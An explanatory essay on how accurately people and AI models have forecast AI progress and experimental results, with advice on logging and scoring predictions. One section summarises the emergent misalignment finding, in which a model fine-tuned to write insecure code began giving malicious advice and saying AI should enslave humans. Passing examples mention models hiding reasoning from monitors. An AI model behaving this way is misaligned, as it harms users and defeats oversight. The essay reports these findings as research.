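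Todd also scored personal forecasts, including one from 2025 that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. That was higher than most people's forecasts, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The same review notes that most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and GDP so far. Forecasters therefore underestimated the pace of progress in AI capabilities much more than the pace of AI's economic effects.

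### Being too low and being too sure

A perfectly calibrated forecaster's median should be too low half of the time, so a median that is too low doesn't show that anyone was overconfident. People with similar information also tend to miss in the same direction, so even a calibrated group can do badly on a single question.

The ranges in the AI Digest survey are more informative. On revenue, only 58% of the 80% ranges contained the answer, so respondents were overconfident on that question. On three of the five benchmarks, about 86% did, slightly more than calibration requires. Over all seven questions, about 702 of 906 ranges (77%) contained the answer, which is close to 80% and much better than the headline revenue result suggests.

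This result is easy to overstate, because the 906 ranges were scored against only seven outcomes and most respondents left the ranges blank. If revenue had only tripled, the same answers would have looked underconfident. Still, the results don't fit the common view that people who are bullish about AI are wildly overconfident.

A small set of Metaculus questions shows the reverse pattern. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looked at 16 questions with numerical answers. About eight of the results should have fallen within the crowd's middle range (from its 25% point to its 75% point), but only two did. If the questions had been independent, a calibrated crowd would do that badly only about once in 500 tries. Eight of the 16 results showed slower progress than the crowd predicted, so it had no obvious bias toward predicting fast or slow progress. The crowd was overconfident,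 and shifting all its forecasts up or down wouldn't have helped.

A forecaster can also underestimate the pace of AI progress and still give good probabilities. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores, as of mid-August, ten predictions for the year that its author made in January. The author had given AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five easier tasks and about a 20% chance of doing each of five harder ones. Among the easier tasks, AI had beaten a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem in that year's Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably made a decent visual novel. It was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party, and a coherent four-minute film looked close. Among the harder tasks, AI had arguably produced mathematics worthy of a top journal, but hadn't planned a wedding.

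If those probabilities were right, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December, and the August tally was roughly on course for that. But the author judged that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected. Both can be true, because the answer to whether AI managed a task by the end of December is the same whether it did so in May or in December.

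Overconfidence can sometimes be detected before the answers are known. The computer scientist Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, put about 30 questions to readers. Half asked for a probability, and half asked for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. If readers' ranges for the same question are far enough apart, many of them must be overconfident.

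Suppose half of the readers give a 90% range of 10 to 20 for some number, and the other half give 30 to 40. Whatever happens, at least half are wrong, although about 90% should be right. Comparing forecasts this way is an attractive test for alignment research because people can apply it today to forecasts about 2045. But it doesn't show which readers are overconfident, and it misses overconfidence that everyone shares, so a group of like-minded colleagues could pass it and all be wrong.

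### Whether forecasters corrected their mistakes

Some forecasters have had several chances to see their errors and try again. The longest series of surveys asks AI researchers when human-level AI will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 24 in those seven years. The paper does not settle whether researchers had learned from recent progress or were following an old habit of predicting such systems in 15 to 25 years.

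The two surveys also had different respondents, and small changes in wording can change answers substantially. Levermore notes that the researchers surveyed in 2016 gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving within 40 years when asked for a date, but only a 30% chance when asked how likely it was within 40 years. Switching from one wording to the other between surveys could therefore make forecasts appear to change a lot even if nobody had changed their mind.

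Surveys that question the same people again avoid part of this problem. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that recontacted people who had answered in 2016. Their forecasts of human-level AI had hardly changed, though the researchers surveyed in 2019 expected many smaller milestones sooner than those surveyed in 2016 had.

The best source of repeated forecasts is now the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In late 2025 the panel forecast AI scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey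 closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted. The model solved five of 15 problems, so luck played some part.

Four months later, the panel forecast a different measure of progress. The research organisation METR estimates the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measuring length by how long the tasks take a human expert. The estimate was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. METR measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

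That looks like the same mistake again. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the panel's earlier surprise came on a different test, and a median near 3.4 hours leaves half of the probability above it. But the experts were predicting that the figure would double about every seven months, which would be surprising from people who had concluded that they kept underestimating AI.

Experts' views of AI's longer-term impact have changed a little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people changed their rating by less than a point, but after the same nine months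 of news, 15% of participants raised theirs by at least a point and 11% lowered theirs by at least a point. The accuracy of these changes can't be checked until 2040.

People can also overcorrect. During the AI Digest survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it. Different people made the two sets of forecasts, so the medians don't show that any individual overreacted. But Epoch AI's reviewer admits to overreacting and expecting a score well above 50%.

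### Authors who grade themselves

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI automating its own research during 2027. Its forecasters later graded their own predictions, and the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had described. Software scores and AI's contribution to research lagged behind the scenario, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead.

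The authors then stretched the rest of the scenario to fit the slower pace, which would put the leap from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for an expected slowdown in computing power moved that to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The method is explicit, since it recalibrates the forecast with one number, but that number depends on how one grades the predictions. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, and the median gives 84%. For one important measure, the length of coding tasks, progress was at 66% of the pace on the authors' published graph but 104% of the pace their model implied, because the graph contained a mistake.

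Their expected dates moved later during 2025, but *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that they had moved slightly earlier again by mid-2026. In an earlier review, *Personal forecasting retrospective*, one of these forecasters describes bringing a median forward to 2050, partly because of surprising results on the MATH benchmark. They clearly change their minds when the evidence changes, but no one can yet tell whether the new dates are better than the old ones, because the predicted events haven't happened.

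Todd gives the most specific account of correcting forecasting errors. The first was to forecast halfway between the slower trend of earlier years and the faster one that began in 2024. The second was to treat a rise from 10% to 12% on a benchmark as as much progress as a rise from 2% to 4%, when a rise from 2% to 4% is closer to one from 10% to 20%. Todd reports fixing both by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately afterwards. If so, learning how benchmarks behave helped Todd, much as the art lecture helped Stone and Opel's students. But this is Todd's own judgement, made when the later forecasts had had less than a year to resolve.

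Planned Obsolescence drew more cautious conclusions from the ten predictions. They were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, and tasks that are easy to specify are easier for AI. Early success on them therefore didn't necessarily make more extreme outcomes more likely.

Other self-graded records have gone on for longer but are harder to learn from. The annual LessWrong review *2025 in AI predictions* found that the predictions it checked about 2025 had mostly overestimated AI, the opposite of Todd's finding. This is probably because, as the review points out, people who make striking near-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI. The State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* covers public predictions that the report has graded since 2018. These predictions don't include probabilities, so even perfect grades couldn't show whether the forecasters were calibrated.

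The grading can also be generous. The State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American labs on a major leaderboard, and marked this as a hit because a Chinese model reached first place in a web development ranking. That satisfies the wording, but a reader who took the prediction to be about the overall lead would have marked it as a miss.

None of these records has a control group, so, as in the Zierikzee weather experiment, a better result in the second year might only mean that events had moved closer to the old forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced the AI Digest's survey for 2026, which will allow some comparison between the two years once its questions resolve. Three of the project's staff finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the first survey, which provides at least a baseline. But people choose whether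 to take part again, and those who did well have more reason to, which could bias the comparison.

Carlini's exercise has a similar limit. Readers who leave an email address get a message each January from 2026 to 2030 showing how their predictions have held up, but the plan doesn't include a second set of predictions, which would show whether they had improved. The monthly expert panel could test the effect of feedback properly and fairly easily by sending scores to a randomly chosen half of its members.

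### Short-run accuracy and existential risk

The tournament's organisers hoped short-range questions would help settle arguments about long-range ones. If the people who forecast 2024 most accurately also gave higher (or lower) chances of extinction by 2100, that would be some reason to trust their view. The organisers divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and found the groups' views on long-term risk hardly differed. The correlations between accuracy and views on long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

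Part of this may be noise. Even with all 169 participants included, a correlation would have to be about 0.15 to stand out from chance, and 38 questions, many of them about events that nearly everyone thought unlikely, measure forecasting skill only roughly. A weak relationship could easily have gone unnoticed, though a strong one would probably have shown up.

The AI Digest survey found a similar result in a very different group. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 and those who expected them later forecast benchmark scores about equally well, and chance could easily explain the difference. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about next year's scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades, differ partly over how well benchmark progress reflects real-world ability.

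The same problem arises when researchers agree about when powerful AI will arrive but disagree about how dangerous it would be. Suppose two researchers both give powerful AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040, but one thinks such AI would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other thinks 0.3%. Their overall probabilities of a catastrophe from AI that arrives by 2040 are 18% and 0.18%, a hundredfold difference. They could still make identical predictions about every benchmark for the next decade, in which case scoring those predictions wouldn't show whose estimate of the danger was better.

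The Forecasting Research Institute brought together two groups, 22 people in all. One group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the other put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Closing the gap this way is hard, because to move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't.

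There is also a limit to how much a single surprise can raise a sceptic's estimate of risk. Suppose a sceptic gives some AI milestone a 10% chance by 2030 and believes that catastrophe is impossible without it. If the milestone arrives, the sceptic's 0.12% estimate of catastrophe can rise to at most 1.2%, because all of the risk was already in that 10% of cases. A sceptic can therefore see AI progress faster than they forecast and coherently remain a sceptic. A string of such surprises should worry them, because it suggests that the beliefs behind the 0.12% are also wrong, and the calculation assumes that those beliefs are right.

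Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in the tournament, with incentives to share the best arguments, didn't close the gap either, and neither side changed its forecasts much.

A researcher's short-range record is still some evidence about their long-range forecasts when the same reasoning produced both. If a researcher dismisses the risk from AI because AI can't do original mathematics, then AI doing original mathematics is evidence against the dismissal. But if their reason is that people would switch off a dangerous system in time, the mathematics is irrelevant, even if they forecast it badly. A colleague who wants to use someone's record therefore needs to know the reasons behind the forecasts as well as the numbers.

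More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A yes would favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, while a no would be very weak evidence for the superforecasters' forecast, favouring it by only 99 to 91.

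## How well researchers predict the results of experiments

Experiments are the most promising place for alignment researchers to keep score, because results arrive within days or weeks and one researcher could check dozens of predictions a year.

Small experiments can be quicker still. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and human experts up to 120 hours to work on a machine-learning problem, running experiments on a single chip. They later analyzed 1,173 scored experiments from 120 of these runs, or nearly ten per run. At that pace, someone who made a 90% prediction before every experiment would take about two months to make 86 predictions, enough to detect ten-point overconfidence. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with fast, clear scoring, and most alignment work is slower. Experiments on the same problem also tend to succeed or fail for the same reasons, so 86 predictions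 about them would be weaker evidence of calibration than 86 independent ones.

Surprisingly few studies have asked researchers to predict experiments, and most of those did not ask for probabilities.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of tricking a model into answering harmful requests. They asked which idea in each pair had done better on most of the paper's tests. They recruited 25 experts on language models, five for each of five topics, including alignment. The experts spent about nine minutes on each answer.

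The majority vote of five experts was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as chance. Using only the best expert on each topic raised the figure to 60%, but this is no evidence that some of the experts had real skill. Wen and colleagues identified the best experts by their scores on these same pairs, with only about nine pairs per topic. If five people guess at random on nine pairs, the best of them will get about 69% right on average.

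Because the experts were tested on only 45 pairs, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. The pairs were also hard, since an AI system that Wen and colleagues trained for the task was right on 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs but only 64.4% of the pairs the experts saw. Experts would probably do better on ordinary pairs, though nobody has checked.

This study measured accuracy and not calibration, since the experts gave an answer and a reason but no probability.

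The trained system shows that past results can be used to improve predictions. The underlying model was right on about 52% of pairs before training and 77% after Wen and colleagues trained it on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs. No researcher will ever get feedback on that many outcomes, and the same training helped an older model much less. A person would need lessons that can be learned from fewer examples. One candidate is that the experts tended to favour mathematically complicated ideas, which misled them when the complicated idea was the worse one.

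### Predicting the size of an effect

AI models can now predict the results of experiments fairly well, though the newer studies don't include human forecasters for comparison. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) showed five recent models a program, its current score and a proposed change, and asked them to predict the new score. Across 269 changes, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49).

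This is mainly a measure of accuracy, but the figures also say something about calibration. Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When a change moved the score by two units (a unit being the typical spread of results on that task), Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2 on average. But any sensible forecaster who can't foresee everything will predict smaller extremes than the ones that occur. Someone deciding how far to trust a prediction needs the reverse comparison, from the prediction to the average result. Dividing R² by the slope of the fitted line gives it:

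0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.80

When Opus 5.5 predicted a gain one unit larger, the actual gain was only about 0.8 units larger. For Kimi K3, the weakest model, it was about 0.62 units larger. On this reading, the models expected slightly too much from their ideas, and a lab could correct for this by shrinking the predictions.

Jaffe and Sherburn ran a similar test on the 1,173 experiments from their runs. The naive forecast was that each experiment would score the same as the one before it. Models have closed about half of the gap between that forecast's error and the lowest possible error, which is above zero because repeating an experiment gives different scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each, this randomness alone produced an error about a third as large as the naive forecast's. A researcher who says "95% likely to beat the old method" about a small expected gain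 may be overconfident simply because they forgot this noise.

The comparison with people in *TasteVal* measures how efficiently a researcher uses computing power. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt at each of eight problems as the standard. Opus 5.5 matched the human results with less than half the computing power, a ratio of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Using computing power efficiently presumably requires good guesses about which experiments will work, but the ratio doesn't measure how accurate or well calibrated stated predictions are.

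One of Jaffe and Sherburn's results bears more directly on keeping score. When they made an older model think for longer between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions of the results and decided beforehand what would make it stop an experiment. It was 1.38 times as efficient as before, but the interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement. The model also read more widely, so even a real gain might have had nothing to do with the predictions.

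Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) measured an AI model's calibration in *Predictive Credit*. For each of 144 planned experiments, they asked the model for a range that it was 80% sure would contain the result, but only about half of the ranges did. Giving the model an AI-written explanation of why the change being tested should work made the ranges 21% wider, but still only about half contained the result. Giving it an explanation that the researchers wrote and knew to be correct made its predictions more accurate. This suggests that writing a plausible justification beside each prediction won't help much if the justification is wrong, although people may respond differently from AI models.

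### Whether safety researchers agree

Safety researchers use much of their judgement to decide which projects are worth starting. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score 135 AI-written research proposals. At first, two researchers who compared the same proposals preferred the same one only 53% of the time. The researchers then discussed the proposals in pairs and revised their scores. After that, judgements they reported strong confidence in matched those of researchers outside the pair 68% of the time, while less confident judgements still matched no better than chance.

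Baig and colleagues built a test from 92 pairs of proposals where a confident researcher had a clear preference. They estimate that other researchers agree with those preferences 77% of the time, while the best AI model they tried, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

TASTE measures agreement with experts, and experts can agree on the wrong answer. Nobody ran the proposed projects, so the ones researchers preferred may have been no more likely to succeed. In Wen and colleagues' study, 75% of individual answers matched the majority of the five experts. This is weak evidence of consensus, because each expert's own answer counts towards the majority, so random guesses would match it 69% of the time.

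Recordings of the discussions show why the safety researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal. In 23%, they had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations. An experiment could settle many of these disagreements and show whose expectations were more accurate.

### The survey on emergent misalignment

Alignment teams have occasionally collected predictions before publishing a result. The best-known case concerns emergent misalignment, which a team including Owain Evans reported in 2025. They trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user, and it began to behave badly in unrelated conversations, giving malicious advice and saying that AI should enslave humans.

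Before publishing their work on emergent misalignment, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Evans, quoted in the blog post on emergent misalignment, reported that the researchers found the real results highly surprising. The follow-up paper *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* treats this as evidence of "an alarming gap in our understanding of model alignment".

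The survey was a useful defence against hindsight. When people online said the result was obvious, Evans could reply that researchers who hadn't seen it did not expect it. Hiding the real results in a longer list was also good design, because asking about one strange outcome would have hinted that it had happened.

The survey is much weaker evidence about researchers' calibration. Evans calls it "a little survey" in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, and respondents rated their surprise instead of giving probabilities. Teams also have most reason to run such a survey when they already have a surprising result. Suppose researchers give each of 100 unlikely outcomes a 5% chance, and five of them happen. If only those five lead to published surveys, the researchers will look wrong every time despite being perfectly calibrated. To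 measure calibration, a team would have to collect predictions for experiments with unsurprising results too.

### Forecasting one's own work and other people's

Medicine has better data on people who predict the results of their own experiments. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, 740 investigators gave probabilities for the outcomes of a trial they were about to run. The table shows the trials whose outcomes were available at the time of the analysis.

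| Event | Trials | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score | Calibration index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive main result | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 0.064 |
| Recruited enough patients | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 0.150 |
| Finished on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 0.406 |

The criteria were strict, since a trial failed if it was one patient short or one day late, but that hardly excuses an average forecast of 72% for something that happened 13% of the time. If the calibration index is the reliability term of the Brier score, recalibration could have lowered the score for finishing on time from 0.52 to about 0.11. Forecasting 13% for every trial would have scored about 0.12, so most of that improvement requires no insight into particular trials. Alignment researchers could check forecasts of their own deadlines in the same way, and would probably find this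 error long before finding one in their scientific predictions.

When one trial succeeded on its main result and another failed, the investigators' forecasts were higher for the successful one about 76% of the time. The figure was 70% for the untrained cancer specialists whom Doussau and colleagues asked about other people's trials, and the two figures are too uncertain to show a real difference. But the specialists were better calibrated, with a calibration index of only 0.01. The investigators seem to have been about as good at telling strong trials from weak ones, but much too hopeful about all of them. These were different trials and different people, and only one in six of the invited investigators replied, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

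The way researchers choose experiments could explain the difference, even if they aren't vain about their own ideas. Suppose a researcher has ten ideas, each with a 40% chance of working, and guesses 55% for half of them and 25% for the rest. These guesses are right on average. But the researcher will naturally run the ideas rated at 55%, and so will be overconfident by 15 points about the experiments they actually do. A colleague who guesses independently about the same experiments doesn't have this problem, because the colleague's guesses weren't used to choose them.

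AI models offer a small check on this explanation. Bansal and colleagues tested whether models expected more from their own ideas and found no such tendency, with a difference of 0.01 units (interval −0.06 to 0.08). The models couldn't select their favourites, because they had to predict the result of every idea they had proposed, including those meant to make the score worse. They also had no careers that depended on the results.

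People who forecast the results of their own experiments can also affect those results. A researcher who has predicted success may keep adjusting an experiment until it succeeds, which makes their original judgement look better than it was.

Researchers can also be poorly calibrated about experiments they aren't involved in. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman, 2017) surveyed 138 experts and 58 trainees about attempts to repeat published experiments on mice. On average, the experts gave a 75% chance that a repeat would again find a statistically significant effect, but none of the five repeats with results did. The experts' Brier score over all their forecasts, including those about the size of the effects, was 0.40, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%.

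If the five attempts had been independent, forecasts of 75% would imply only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that all would fail. They weren't independent, because one project ran them all under the same rules, and critics blamed those rules for some of the failures. The experts were also more optimistic about studies close to their own research, but no more accurate about them and, if anything, less so. An alignment researcher who works on monitors may therefore misjudge other people's monitors for some of the same reasons that they misjudge their own.

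### Knowing which results are predictable

Experts may be better at recognising which questions they can answer. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked experts in physics, chemistry and biology to predict the results of recent experiments in their own subfields. The experts were right only about 20% of the time. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how predictable each result was without running the experiment. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable.

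Sehwag and colleagues call this strong calibration, but a rating from 1 to 5 isn't a probability, so the result is closer to discrimination. This is still encouraging for keeping score, because a formula can't supply discrimination. With enough past results, a lab could turn the ratings into probabilities by looking up how often answers with each rating had been right. The AI models in the study, which were about a year old by the end of 2026, had similar overall accuracy, but their ratings were almost no help in judging which answers to trust.

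The cancer researchers showed the opposite pattern, with more confident people making worse forecasts. Both findings can be true because one compares the same person's accuracy on easier and harder questions, while the other compares confident people with cautious ones. Some people are bolder than others, and boldness made forecasts less accurate when all the replications failed. A lab should therefore be warier of believing its most confident researcher than of believing a researcher who says one question is more predictable than another.

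### A working system for collecting forecasts

Social scientists already have a shared place for recording predictions, the Social Science Prediction Platform, led by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Eva Vivalt. Research teams post a description of a study there before its results are known. BITSS's *Forecasting Social Science Results* explains that researchers had begun to collect forecasts for their own studies, but had no common standards and nowhere to keep the forecasts.

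On the Social Science Prediction Platform, a research team writes a short survey, and forecasters estimate the effects the team will find in its study. Recent surveys took five to ten minutes and had a closing date. One was about a tax exemption on food in Papua New Guinea, and another was about a programme in India that subsidises rice seed and gives farmers information on managing crop residue. The founders have also used the platform for their own research, and in 2025 DellaVigna and Vivalt invited people to forecast how accurate the platform's forecasters would be.

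In an early talk, *Forecasting Research Results*, Vivalt gave several reasons for teams to take part. Forecasts can show which outcomes are too predictable to be worth measuring. They can also make a finding of no effect more interesting and easier to publish if experts had expected a large effect. A team that wants help with its design has to see the forecasts early, while a team that wants to show it wasn't influenced should see them only after finishing the analysis. The platform records when each team got access. The practical benefits matter because people will keep using a system that helps with their current project, whereas better calibration is a distant and uncertain reward.

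*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) covers all 100 projects posted from 2020 to 2024 and their 53,298 forecasts, though only 66 projects had results. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast still predicted well which effects would be large. Expertise in the field didn't improve accuracy, and greater confidence was associated with lower accuracy, as with the cancer researchers. These findings are mostly about accuracy, because forecasters predicted effect sizes, not the probability that something would happen.

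Some forecasters were more accurate than others across studies, so the platform's records can help teams decide whose forecasts to rely on. The evidence that forecasters learn is weaker. A panel of motivated people who forecast repeatedly was more accurate, but repeat forecasters in general were not, as they should have been if practice and seeing results were enough. The panel may have done well because its members were keen or talented to begin with.

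### The study nobody has run

None of this research follows researchers as they record probabilities for their experiments, see the results and make new predictions. The investigators forecast one trial each. Wen and colleagues' experts answered one batch of questions. Doussau and colleagues gave cancer specialists feedback on only five past trials, and the platform's repeat forecasters chose how often to return.

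A study of alignment researchers would take fairly little extra work, because they are already running the experiments. Suppose 40 researchers each recorded 50 predictions, and 20 of them regularly saw summaries of their own calibration while the other 20 only kept the log. If the predictions were independent, a difference of about six percentage points in overconfidence between the groups would be large enough to detect. If the predictions were correlated, the study would need more of them, perhaps several times as many, but a few large labs could still supply them within a year or two.

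## How alignment researchers and labs could record and check predictions

Until someone runs that study, alignment researchers who want to keep score of their predictions have to build a method from evidence about students, doctors, analysts and volunteer forecasters. The table gives one such method for an individual researcher, with the evidence for each part, but nobody has tested the parts together.

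| Practice | Supporting evidence | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Write the probability and the test for success before the experiment | People misremember what they expected, and a fifth of the Canadian analysts' numerical forecasts had no clear outcome | Experiments on memory, and one agency's records |
| Start from how often similar experiments have worked | Training that taught this made tournament forecasters more accurate | Randomised trials, though the training also taught other methods |
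| Review results in batches and write down a correction | Students who had to work out their own overconfidence improved, while those who only saw scores often did not | Randomised experiments, with mixed results |
| Compare forecasts with a simple baseline | Typical members of the existential risk tournament did not beat "no change" or the current trend | Tournament results |
| Predict every experiment of a chosen kind | Easy questions make a forecaster look good | Inference |
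| Keep experiments, capabilities and risks in separate records | Calibration often fails to carry over between kinds of question | Inference from experiments and weather records |

### Writing an entry

An entry takes two or three minutes to write, and might look like this:

*70% that the lie detector we trained on the small model will catch at least 80% of the false answers in our test set for the large model, with at most 5% false alarms. Three of our last five detectors kept working on a larger model. This one could fail because the large model gives longer answers.*

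The test for success has to be precise. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for lessons in old forecasts of ten years or more and found many too vague to judge. Even a precise forecast can't be scored if nobody takes the measurement. The charity evaluator GiveWell describes an example in *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024). Its researchers had predicted what their cost-effectiveness estimate for a water programme would be by April 2023, but by then they had too little new data to update the estimate. Researchers should therefore choose a measurement that they or someone else will make anyway.

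Writing down a reason may not improve the forecast, since plausible but wrong explanations didn't help the AI model that Ning and colleagues tested. The reason is more useful afterwards, for working out why a forecast was wrong. *Takeaways from calibration training* covers about 500 practice questions and about 100 predictions about everyday life. Only three of the ten everyday events that the author called 67% likely happened. For many of those ten, the author had found no comparable events and had gone with a gut feeling, which always came out at two thirds.

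A calibrated person would do that badly about 2% of the time. Someone who checks many probability levels will eventually find one that looks this bad, so the result may just be bad luck. But the author could look for a cause only by remembering how they chose each number, and a researcher with 120 old predictions will not remember.

Researchers who choose what to predict can improve their scores by choosing easy questions, perhaps without noticing. Greenberg points out that when a 50% answer scores zero points, people can also use it to skip any question they don't want to think about. A better policy is to predict the result of every experiment above a certain size, such as those that use more than an hour of computing time. A colleague can then check the log against the lab's computing records for missing predictions.

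The researcher should keep three separate records, including one for experiments and one for capabilities. The experiment record can have enough results to score within months. The capability record might include an entry such as "a model will pass this hacking benchmark by June". It may have only ten or twenty results a year, many of which depend on the same few model releases, so comparing its predictions with the current trend will be more informative than a calibration chart.

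The risk record should contain each estimate, the reasons for it and the observations that would change it. For example, a researcher might write that they would double their estimate if a model hid its reasoning from a monitor during ordinary use. Nobody can usefully score this record. If a researcher publishes a good Brier score for predictions about experiments beside a 0.1% estimate of catastrophe, readers may trust the estimate more, although the score is no evidence that 0.1% is a better figure than 1%.

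### A year of 120 predictions

Suppose a researcher predicts 120 experiments in a year and gives each one of four probabilities of success. These results are invented.

| Stated probability | Predictions | Came true | Share | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 7 | 35% | 18–57% |
| 50% | 25 | 12 | 48% | 30–67% |
| 70% | 35 | 21 | 60% | 44–74% |
| 90% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 60–86% |

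Only the 90% predictions are clearly miscalibrated. A calibrated person would get 30 or fewer of those 40 right about once in 200 tries. The shortfall in the 70% group could easily be luck.

The ranges assume that the predictions are independent. If the 40 predictions gave only as much information as 20 independent ones, because the experiments shared models and data, the range in the last row would widen to 53–89%, and the overconfidence would be barely detectable.

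The researcher's Brier score is 0.233. Suppose 55% of the team's similar experiments worked the year before. Someone who wrote 55% every time would have scored 0.244. The researcher's score is 0.011 better, but luck could have moved that difference by about 0.04 in either direction, so the record does not yet show that the researcher's judgement improves on last year's rate. Removing all the miscalibration would have doubled the lead.

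A colleague could now fit the formula that Mandel and Barnes used for the Canadian analysts, which raises the odds to a power. The best power here is about 0.5, which means taking the square root of the odds. Odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so 90% becomes 75%. Similarly, 70% becomes 60%, 30% becomes 40%, and 50% doesn't change. On the same 120 predictions, the formula lowers the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.223.

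That test flatters the formula, because the colleague chose the power to fit those predictions. A fair test applies the same formula to new ones. Suppose that in the next six months the researcher makes 60 more predictions, and these come true:

- 3 of 10 at 30%
- 6 of 12 at 50%
- 12 of 18 at 70%
- 16 of 20 at 90%

The Brier score is 0.209 with or without the formula. The formula still helps a little at 90%, where 80% of the predictions came true, but it makes the 30% and 70% predictions slightly worse. Bad luck may have exaggerated the overconfidence in the first year. Or the researcher may have seen the table and become more careful about saying 90%, in which case the formula adjusted for a fault the researcher had already corrected. Over both periods, 46 of the 60 predictions at 90% came true, so the researcher should probably say something closer to 80% when inclined to say 90%, and use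 no formula on the rest.

Recording and reviewing predictions takes a researcher about ten hours a year, if each entry takes three minutes and each of the two reviews takes two hours. More frequent reviews would mostly show noise.

### Two funders that scored their forecasts

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving, is the closest precedent. According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, the organization began recording numerical predictions in early 2016. Staff who recommend a grant can add predictions to their write-up, for instance that the recipient will hire analysts within three months. They later mark each one true or false, and a dashboard shows them their calibration.

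*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analysed the 743 predictions that staff had marked by March 2022. The table combines the original ten bands into five.

| Stated probability | Predictions | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 86 | 17% |
| 20–40% | 133 | 33% |
| 40–60% | 251 | 53% |
| 60–80% | 224 | 67% |
| 80–100% | 49 | 80% |

The staff were well calibrated, except that only five of the eight predictions above 90% came true. Yet their Brier score was 0.217, not much better than the 0.25 they would have got by always predicting 50%. Prieto puts the discrimination term at 0.037, which leaves about 0.004 for miscalibration, so perfect recalibration would have improved the score only to about 0.213. These forecasters mainly needed to know more about which grants would succeed. According to Prieto, a colleague suggested that this would take much more time per forecast, since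 staff made most of them in seconds or minutes.

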